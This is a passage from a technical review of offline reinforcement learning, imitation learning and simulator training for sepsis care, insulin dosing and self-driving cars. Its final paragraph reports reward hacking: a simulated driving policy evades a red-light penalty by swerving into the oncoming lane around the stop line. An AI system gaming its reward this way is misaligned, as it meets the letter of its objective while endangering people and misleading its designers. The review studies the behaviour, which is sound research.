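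A developer who has to keep regular time steps can shorten them. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, using the same training procedure and the same 18,377 intensive care stays for sepsis. They scored policies by estimated survival, and the clinicians' figure was 94.1%. On one-hour data, the policies trained with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps scored 95.8%, 96.3%, 97.6% and 93.3% respectively, but the four-hour policy's estimate was based on the equivalent of only about 26 patients. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%.

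Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the ranking changed when they used a different estimate of the clinicians' behaviour in training. They kept only stays long enough for every step size, which removed patients who died or left within hours. They also computed every score from binned records, which Frost and colleagues found give overly optimistic estimates. Shorter steps are still a sensible default, but one-hour windows leave most fast responses reversed.

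### When the clinician knew something the record lacks

A row with correct timestamps can still omit the reason for the action. A clinician may give a drug because a patient looks grey and exhausted, without recording that observation. This is called hidden confounding. An unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome, so the outcomes that follow an action do not reflect its effect alone.

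Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look very ill to the clinician at the bedside and are much more likely to receive a certain drug.

| How the patient looked | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

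The drug lowers mortality in both groups. But the learner has only the bottom row, where patients who received the drug died almost twice as often, so it learns to withhold the drug from everyone. An estimate from the same records would put mortality under this policy at 18%. The true figure is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%, which is higher than the 25.5% under the clinicians. Adding more patients to the records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

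Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn about a version of this in end-of-life care. When a patient moves to comfort care, staff withdraw treatment. If the data omit that decision, a policy may learn to withdraw treatment from patients who could have recovered. In the paper's driving example, unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both braking and the chance of an accident. Braking could then look dangerous because drivers brake more on ice.

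The best remedy is to record the missing factor, but some methods use stand-ins for it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) tested one such method in a simulated intensive care unit where the clinician knew about patients' frailty but the dataset did not include it. The method reduced the error in the predicted course of illness at later steps. Stand-ins have to satisfy assumptions about cause and effect that often cannot be confirmed from ordinary records.

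A developer can also calculate how much a hidden factor could skew the results, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The developer sets a limit on the factor's influence and works out the range of results that fit the data. In the example, suppose a patient's chance of receiving the drug could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on something unrecorded. Each treated patient then stands for between 1.25 and 5 patients, and the 500 treated patients must together stand for all 1,000. In the worst case, the 100 who count five times all died, and mortality with the drug is 58%. In the best case, every death counts only 1.25 times, and mortality is 21%. The same calculation for patients who did not receive the drug gives 11% to 45%. Because the ranges overlap, the records cannot show whether the drug helps, and a policy should not stop giving it on this evidence.

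### When a driving model copies the driver

In driving data, the problem is often an input that should have been left out, whereas hidden confounding arises when a cause is missing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, the model brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the model brakes. This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

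The most common form involves the driver's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. Suppose the log has ten frames a second, with 30 seconds of waiting followed by 10 seconds of driving. A model that repeats the last action is right on 399 of the 400 frames, or 99.75%, but a car it controlled would never move off. The model can do this without the previous action as an input if it can infer that action from two successive images.

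Recent history is useful to a driver, but giving it to a driving model can make the model drive worse. De Haan and colleagues report results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, in which two otherwise identical models learned to drive, one with the car's past positions and one without. The model with history predicted held-out human driving better. When it drove, however, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model, although the collision counts varied widely.

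Insulin data can have the same weakness. If a developer splits a two-hour infusion into twelve ten-minute decisions, repeating the previous rate is correct for eleven of them, so the one decision that matters is a small part of the training signal.

Researchers have tried many remedies. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes planners whose developers masked the car's own speed or removed the vehicle in front during part of training, so that the model could not rely on either. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to detect leftover information about the previous action, and trained the policy to remove it. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy for many possible sets of causes, then found the right set by testing the policy on each or asking an expert. This method works well in a simulator but is much harder to use with patients.

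Removing one shortcut can lead a model to use another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) withheld the last command from a drone controller, which then relied on measured velocity instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed its own fix or expensive help from a live expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another.

A driving model can score well on a popular benchmark without any information about the current traffic around it. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a model's live camera images with stored images from earlier drives past the same place, which showed the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan, the model achieved 91.1 points, compared with 93.7 with live images. The car's initial speed and acceleration often showed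 that the human driver had already begun to brake, so the model only had to continue braking.

On Bench2Drive, the score fell from 61.0 to 34.7. Its drives start from a standstill, last much longer than NAVSIM's recordings, and respond to what the model does. The first result therefore depends heavily on how NAVSIM divides and scores its recordings, and does not mean that cameras are unnecessary or that the original model did not use them.

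### Checks to run before training

Most of these faults leave traces that a developer can look for before training, or with a trial model that takes little compute. The first few checks apply mainly to medical records and the last two mainly to driving logs, although dosing data can also fail the last two.

1. Rebuild a few dozen rows by hand from the raw events. Everything in the state should have been available before the action. For a laboratory test, the relevant time is when the result reached the ward, not when a nurse drew the blood.
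2. Count how many readings share a window with the response they prompted, how many dangerous readings disappear into a normal average, and how many windows contain two or more dose changes. If the numbers are high, shorten the windows or build rows around decisions.
3. Prepare the data with at least two step sizes and compare the recommendations. A recommendation that changes with the step size may be a product of the preparation.
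4. Compare the recorded doses with pump logs where they exist. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) points out that the medication in a record may differ from what staff gave, and that such errors may be more common for sicker patients.
5. Ask clinicians what they act on that the database omits. Mark the moment when a patient moves to comfort care. If a trial policy withholds a standard treatment from the sickest patients, suspect hidden confounding before believing it has made a discovery.
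6. Measure how well past actions alone predict the next one. Wen and colleagues ran this test on six simulated robots, and in every case the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. Score the trial model separately on the moments when the expert changed what they were doing, because overall accuracy hides them.
7. Train a version without the input that ought to matter most, such as the live camera or the latest glucose reading. If its score barely drops, a high score on that test is no evidence that the full model uses the input.

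## Learning from records without trusting actions they do not cover

Records that pass all of these checks still contain outcomes only for the actions that people took. Offline reinforcement learning has to compare those actions with others, and it can choose an action because the records contain little about it. Imitation learning avoids the comparison by copying the recorded actions, but small mistakes in copying can lead the policy into situations the records do not cover.

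### How rarely used doses come to look best

Suppose a policy for sepsis chooses among 25 combinations of five intravenous fluid levels and five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. All 25 have the same true value, and each estimate of that value has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The policy picks the combination with the highest estimate, which is too high by about two units on average.

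The errors are rarely equal in practice. If clinicians use three of the combinations often, the estimates for those three might have errors of 0.1 while the other 22 have errors of 1. The highest estimate then almost always belongs to one of the 22, so the policy tends to choose the treatments with the least evidence.

Bellman updates pass the error on to earlier decisions. A common method, Q-learning, adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards this target:

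$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Each update takes the highest estimate at the next step, which is the overstated one, and adds it to the value of the current step. If every step introduces a new error of two units, the overstatement grows to about 36 units over 20 decisions with a discount factor of 0.99. With GLUCOSE's factor of 0.67, it would level off at about six.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error. A policy that learns by live trial eventually corrects the error, because it tries the overvalued action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. Learning from fixed records doesn't allow this correction, because the policy can't try the action.

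To demonstrate the problem, they trained two learners on a simulated hopping robot with the same algorithm and data, but only one of them controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, a learner trained on a million steps recorded from an expert soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data.

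### How an imitator's mistakes add up

Suppose a policy that imitates a human driver acts ten times a second and picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations in the driver's log. Over ten seconds, or 100 steps, it would make one mistake on average if it stayed in such situations. But one mistake may leave the car half a metre outside its lane, where the driver never went, and the 1% figure does not apply there. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The probability that the first mistake has happened by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, so the expected number of wrong actions is:

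$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

For 50 steps the sum is about 11, so doubling the length of the drive more than triples the number of mistakes, an effect called compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If each step costs at most 1 and the imitator's error rate on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $\varepsilon T^2$. For the 100-step drive, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 100, so the bound allows failure at every step. They also cite a milder case, in which a second mistake can cancel the first. With the same figures, that case would produce about 29 mistakes.

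Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert which action they would have taken in each state it reaches.
3. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that does best in validation.

The policy now has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The main term in the bound on its extra cost falls to $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within about a step, $u$ is about 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds a cost of about 1. If a single mistake puts the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and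 the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it outperformed earlier methods and crashes harmed no one. Using DAgger on a ward would mean giving patients a half-trained policy's doses to find out which states they lead to. A clinician could veto the worst doses, but the policy would then never reach the states where it most needs labels. On a public road, the car would have to drift towards the kerb before a driver could show it how to recover. Human drivers can instead get into trouble deliberately and record how they recover, but Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, call this highly costly because it has to cover so many situations. Developers can also look for recovery states in a simulator, for instance through self-play.

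Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the performance gap between the imitator and the expert need only grow in proportion to $T$, as with DAgger, rather than quadratically. Their result applies to imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's action. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that one policy is used at every step, and that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly.

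Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make the problem much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, in a constructed worst case, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in the system die out by themselves. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning that produces such a policy from expert data alone. The paper proves that expert data with enough variety avoids the problem, and in its simulations, policies that committed to several actions at a time did better. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that, after they adjusted rewards for task length, its shortfall relative to the expert did not grow as the task got longer.

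### Restricting or penalising unfamiliar actions

The most direct remedy for extrapolation error is to take the maximum only over actions that people took in similar states:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a':\;\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')>0}Q(s',a')$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. A developer would normally require more than one recorded case, for example by excluding any dose that clinicians chose less than 5% of the time. In the sepsis example, limiting the choice to the three common combinations cuts the overstatement from about two units to less than 0.1.

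Fujimoto, Meger and Precup extended this to continuous actions with batch-constrained Q-learning. A generative model proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a finite, deterministic environment, a simple version of the method never does worse than the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee does not apply to hospital patients, because they do not respond deterministically.

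Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of those the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, to the usual squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its Bellman target $y$:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

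The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers the Q-values of whichever actions look best. The term after the minus sign raises the Q-values of recorded actions back up. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the squared term also ties the Q-values of recorded actions to their observed results, so the penalty mostly lowers the Q-values of other actions.

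For a closely related version, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the resulting underestimate. If a policy always gives a treatment that clinicians chose with probability $p$, the penalty at each step is $\alpha(1/p-1)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for a treatment clinicians gave half the time and 0.49 for one they gave 2% of the time. An unusual treatment therefore needs a much higher estimated benefit before the policy will choose it.

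Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods on benchmark tasks. But its results depend on the quality of the records. In tests on two simulated robots, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL did worse as the share of random actions in the data rose.

Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Suppose clinicians give one dose to 80% of patients in some state, with a value of 0, and another dose to 20%, with a value of 1. The average value is 0.2, but a good policy could achieve 1. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate the state's value $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared error:

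$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the set of records. When $\tau$ is 0.5, estimates that are too low count the same as estimates that are too high, and $V$ is the average, 0.2. When $\tau$ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, and $V$ rises to 0.69. When $\tau$ is 0.99, $V$ is 0.96, close to the value of the best recorded dose.

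The method fits each Q-value to the average of $r+\gamma V(s')$ over recorded outcomes, so that one lucky recovery does not make a dose look good. It then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. If $\beta$ is 3, the better dose gets about 20 times the weight of the usual one, and the policy gives it to 83% of patients instead of 20%.

Other methods learn a model of the dynamics and reduce the reward wherever that model is uncertain. *MOPO* (2020) trains several models on the same records and replaces the estimated reward $\hat r$ with:

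$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

One choice for $u$ is the largest distance between any model's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose five models predict glucose after 4 units of insulin as 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 mg/dl, and after 9 units as 60, 80, 95, 110 and 130 mg/dl. Then $u$ is 2 for 4 units and 35 for 9 units, so with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the deductions are 0.02 and 0.35. A developer with enough records to count each state and action can base the penalty on those counts instead, as *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) does.

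Results for these penalties are mixed. In *MOPO*'s tests on simulated robots, policies with a penalty did significantly better than those without one. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) tried the method on a sepsis simulator, found that it did not seem to work well with discrete states and actions, and switched to a simpler version. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that well-calibrated penalties should in theory allow only safe improvements, but that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the data include the expert's actions. Models trained on the same records can also agree on a wrong prediction.

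### Correcting the mix of states in imitation

Imitation learning has no value estimates to penalise, but a developer can change how much each recorded example counts. A driving log might contain ten frames a second from motorways and two a second from junctions, so the trained policy would neglect junctions. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, look for the mix of states $d$ in which the imitator $\pi$ differs most from the expert $\pi_E$, and train against that mix:

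$$\min_\pi\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi_E(s))\big]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the imitator's error, and the last term penalises mixes far from the recorded one, $d_D$. The method also requires that some policy could produce the mix, which prevents it from putting all its weight on a single difficult frame. In practice, the method weights each recorded example, and states where the imitator does badly tend to get more weight.

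A state with no examples cannot receive a weight, so Yoon and Seo add demonstrations by novices and imperfect experts, which cover more states. They train a second network to estimate the probability $d(s,a)$ that an example came from the expert data, and weight the example by $d/(1-d)$. An example with a probability of 0.2 counts a quarter as much as one with 0.5. On simulated robots with added noise, the approach performed better than the methods they compared it with.

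### Keeping patients in familiar states

A treatment policy can choose a familiar action at every step and still lead to an unfamiliar state. Many patients with sepsis receive a litre of fluid in four hours, but far fewer receive that much in each of six consecutive four-hour periods. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with CQL may encounter unfamiliar states once deployed.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that limiting actions is therefore not enough. They train a classifier, the "guardian", to recognise combinations of state and action that are rare in the records. The policy maximises its return in a learned model of patients while keeping the expected discounted number of rare combinations under a limit. Separate limits cover blood oxygen below 92% and low urine output.

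They tested the method on 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis, divided into four-hour windows. The state had 13 features, and the policy set continuous doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug. The reward was the inverse of a standard organ-failure score. In plots of the states each policy reached, CQL and the other unguarded methods often went outside the recorded range, while the guarded versions stayed close to it.

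| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Average return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 73.5 | 6.32% |
| CQL | 79% | 93.3 | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 110.3 | 5.53% |
| Model-based, no guardian | near 0% | 7.7 | not available |
| Model-based with guardian | 55% | 111.0 | 1.38% |

The last row gives the paper's main results, a 78% fall in estimated mortality and a 51% rise in return, but these are weak evidence about real patients. The mortality figures come from a simulator that predicts each next state from similar past patients, and the model-based policies were trained in the same kind of simulator. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting errors that both simulators share. In addition, the mathematical guarantee applies to a different form of classifier from the one used in the experiments.

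The guardian raised CQL's average return, but estimated mortality also rose, by slightly more than the typical variation between training runs. Plain CQL beat the clinicians on both return and estimated mortality, which contradicts Yan and colleagues' claim that CQL can only imitate clinicians. Their narrower claim, that familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar states, is much better supported. The unguarded model-based policy had near-zero agreement with clinicians, which shows how far a policy can stray from practice when nothing keeps it near the records.

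### A policy that mostly defers to clinicians

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took a more cautious approach with PROP-RL, a pipeline for training treatment policies from hospital records. They applied it to loop diuretics, drugs that help the body get rid of excess fluid. The policy decides once a day whether to give one. The data came from 36,570 stays at one American hospital. They used stays from 2015 to 2018 for development and stays from 2019 for testing.

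The pipeline has five steps:

1. Divide the development data into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Compress 243 features into a small number of patient states. The number of states and the way they are defined are settings to tune, and the final version had 60 states.
3. Estimate how often clinicians gave the drug in each state.
4. Train policies that avoid actions clinicians rarely chose and parts of the data with high uncertainty. Choose the settings that do well across all ten divisions, and retrain on the full development set. Where neither action makes much difference to the outcome, leave the decision to the clinician.
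5. Estimate the final policy's results on the 2019 patients.

The final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states and recommended the majority's choice in 22. It went against the majority in the other two, where it always recommended the drug and clinicians gave it about a third of the time. The policy's action differed from the recorded one in about 7% of the daily windows in the test data.

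Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7% across all test patients, though the 95% interval for the reduction just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points for the reduction. That second estimate was only about as precise as one based on 550 stays, because few patients had received the treatment the policy would have chosen.

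Without deferral, no policy matched enough of the recorded treatment for a reliable estimate. When the researchers kept deferral but used a single split of the data and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%.

The two disputed states still need a prospective study. Patients in them were slightly older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which may explain why clinicians hesitated to give the drug. They may have given it mainly to patients who looked stronger, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this hidden confounding may remain. Lee and colleagues also say that a policy fit for clinical use would need exact doses and more flexible timing.

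### What caution costs

These methods all give up possible improvement for a more reliable estimate, a trade-off that Kostrikov and colleagues describe for offline reinforcement learning generally. In the example with two doses, clinicians gave the apparently better dose to 20% of patients, and its estimated advantage was one unit. If a policy weighs that advantage against the CQL-style penalty for a single decision, with penalty weight $\alpha$, the best share of patients to give that dose is $0.2+0.08/\alpha$, capped at 100%.

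| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Patients who get the rarer dose | Gain if the estimate is right | Loss if the dose is really one unit worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A heavier penalty reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. The right penalty depends on how much the developer trusts the estimate, and the developer usually has to choose it without new trials. A policy that copies clinicians exactly has the most reliable estimate, because the records show its results directly, but it cannot do better than the clinicians.

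### Gaps in the records and differences between places

All of these methods measure unfamiliarity against the source domain's records, so they offer little protection when the same action has different results elsewhere. Seo and colleagues state that their method does not address changes in dynamics. Training for the worst case over a set of possible environments is a separate approach to that problem.

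In the earlier insulin example, 4 units caused hypoglycaemia three times as often at the second hospital as at the source hospital. If the source hospital's clinicians gave 4 units to thousands of patients with a reading of 200, models trained on those records would agree closely about the dose's effects, and CQL's penalty would be small. A guardian might detect that the second hospital's patients had unusual measurements, but not that patients with the same measurements responded differently. Even if the penalty were heavy enough to make the policy copy the source hospital's clinicians, the policy would still recommend 4 units at the second hospital, where 2 units is the better dose.

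## Training in a simulator and moving the policy to reality

A simulator lets researchers test actions that do not appear in recorded data, but the results come from a model of patients or traffic. A policy that does well in the simulator may do worse in reality, a loss of performance called the sim-to-real gap. The size of the gap depends on what the simulator leaves out and how much the policy's success relied on those omissions.

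### What each kind of simulator leaves out

The fastest driving simulators represent vehicles as boxes and lanes as lines, and give each simulated driver a list of positions and speeds instead of images. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.3 million steps a second on one server-grade graphics processor (GPU), where a step is one decision by one road user. At ten decisions a second, that is 36 hours of driving experience every second. CARLA, which renders camera views, runs at only tens of frames a second.

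Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TerraTransfer* that a policy trained on boxes never encounters brake lights or hand signals. Their simulator also gave the policy little exposure to pedestrians and cyclists, and only partly supported junctions with traffic lights.

Other simulators rebuild recorded drives. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs of colour, which a computer can draw from new viewpoints. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to rebuild 4,305 risky clips from 2,000 hours of human driving. The images get worse away from the recorded path, so training ends an episode when the car strays too far. The policy therefore gets no practice at recovering from larger errors.

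Other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy's car does. If it brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind hits it. After a collision from behind, RAD's training favours acceleration, so it may teach the policy to speed up where a real driver behind would have slowed down.

A generative model can generate the missing views. The Waymo World Model, announced in 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. It produces camera images and matching lidar readings (laser measurements of distance). Engineers control it by choosing the car's actions, rearranging the road and traffic, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. However, a realistic image of an elephant is not evidence of how a real one would react to a car, and Waymo's announcement gives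 no measurements of how closely generated scenes match real ones.

Medical simulators usually consist of equations that describe processes in the body. The best known for diabetes is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations describe how glucose moves from a meal through the gut into the blood, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the tissues where it acts. Each virtual patient has different parameters, such as how strongly insulin lowers their glucose.

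In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of automated insulin control. Developers can therefore go straight from virtual patients to a first human study, which they still have to run. The first version of the simulator kept each patient's sensitivity to insulin constant through the day, but later versions let it vary. The standard equations still leave out illness and emotional stress. They also describe people with type 1 diabetes in daily life, so they would be a poor test of GLUCOSE, whose patients had just had heart surgery.

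### Self-play

A driving simulator needs other road users, and in self-play copies of the policy fill those roles. The procedure has four steps:

1. Place several dozen vehicles on a stretch of map, each with a random size, starting speed and destination.
2. Let the same policy control every vehicle, using only the information available to that vehicle.
3. Score each vehicle for progress, collisions and other results, and pool their experience.
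4. Update the policy, put the new version in every vehicle, and repeat.

The vehicles crash often at first. As they improve, the traffic around them also improves, which creates new situations without anyone having to design them. Training also produces many near misses and recoveries, which are rare in human driving logs.

Most of these projects use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the fourth step. The advantage $A$ of an action is the return that followed it minus the return the policy expected. If $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises:

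$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Xiong and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action with a probability of 20% turned out well, raising its probability above 24% in that update does not increase PPO's objective any further, so one lucky episode cannot change the policy much.

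When copies of one policy train together, they can learn behaviour that works only with each other. For example, when two cars reach a junction, either can go first as long as the other waits. Human drivers decide by right of way, but the copies may learn any rule that avoids a crash.

More self-play also brings diminishing gains. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most remaining failures of a well-trained policy are timeouts, in which a car keeps yielding and never reaches its destination. They rewind the simulator to a point before the failure and retry with more cautious or more aggressive driving styles. The policy then learns from retries that succeed without causing new or earlier accidents for other vehicles. This method resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts with 1 billion further steps, compared with 100 billion in the original training.

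### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator itself. Before each episode, a program draws a set of properties $\xi$, such as tyre grip and steering response, from ranges the developer has chosen. If $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those properties, training aims for the best average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

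Randomisation trains a policy across a range of simulators, in the hope that a policy able to cope with all of them will also cope with reality. A separate approach is to train for the worst case instead of the average.

Developers must decide whether the policy receives values such as the gains, which are numbers that multiply each steering or acceleration command. Sisask and colleagues chose differently from Xiong and colleagues about the gains.

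| Property | Sisask and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering gain | 0.9 to 1.1, hidden | 0.5 to 1.5, visible |
| Acceleration or throttle gain | 0.9 to 1.1, hidden | 0.5 to 1.5, visible |
| Vehicle size | bicycle to bus, visible | cars 3.5 to 5.5 metres long, visible |
| Reward weights | random, mostly visible | random, visible |

Suppose a bend needs a wheel angle of 10 degrees, and the steering gain is 1.1. A policy that receives the gain as an input can command 9.1 degrees and get 10, while one that doesn't may command 10 degrees and get 11. At 5 metres per second, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase would then be about 0.3 metres off its line after two seconds, unless the policy corrected the error. Giving the policy such values therefore allows more precise control, but someone has to measure them on the real car. Without them, the policy has to drive in a way that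 works across their whole range.

Random reward weights make the simulated drivers behave differently. A copy of the policy with a small penalty for collisions drives recklessly, and the other copies have to respond to it. In the Tartu simulator, the collision weight was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. About 19% of random pairs would include at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, but such vehicles were involved in 49% of collisions. For tests, the developer sets the weights to fixed values.

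### Gigaflow and the Tartu study

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, which combined self-play with randomisation. Its policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human examples. When tested against copies of itself, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). It also scored above 90 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, but its training maps were variants of CARLA's own, so the benchmark roads resembled those it had trained on.

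In August 2026 Sisask and colleagues reported trying to build on this work, aiming eventually to drive a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city covering 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and put 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres wide, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The traffic lights were off in half the episodes and changed at random in the rest.

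The group trained two policies, each for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. Both had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The Deep Sets policy had a memory of earlier moments, while the Transformer policy used only the current one. The table gives their CARLA driving scores out of 100, which combine route completion with penalties for infractions. The share of the route completed is in brackets.

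| Benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

Even these scores depended on varying the hidden steering and acceleration gains during training. In the training simulator, the policy sets the steering angle and acceleration directly, whereas CARLA's vehicles respond in a more complicated way. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Varying the gains by only 10% either way was enough to get them moving along the routes. The Transformer has no memory, so it can't work out CARLA's steering response and presumably learned to keep correcting its position instead.

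Many of the Transformer's penalties were for red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 violations by hand and attributed about 84% to the policy following the red-light rule in their training simulator, which differs from CARLA's. Their simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

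In the other 16%, the policy avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the simulated stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet it rarely ran red lights, and they do not know why.

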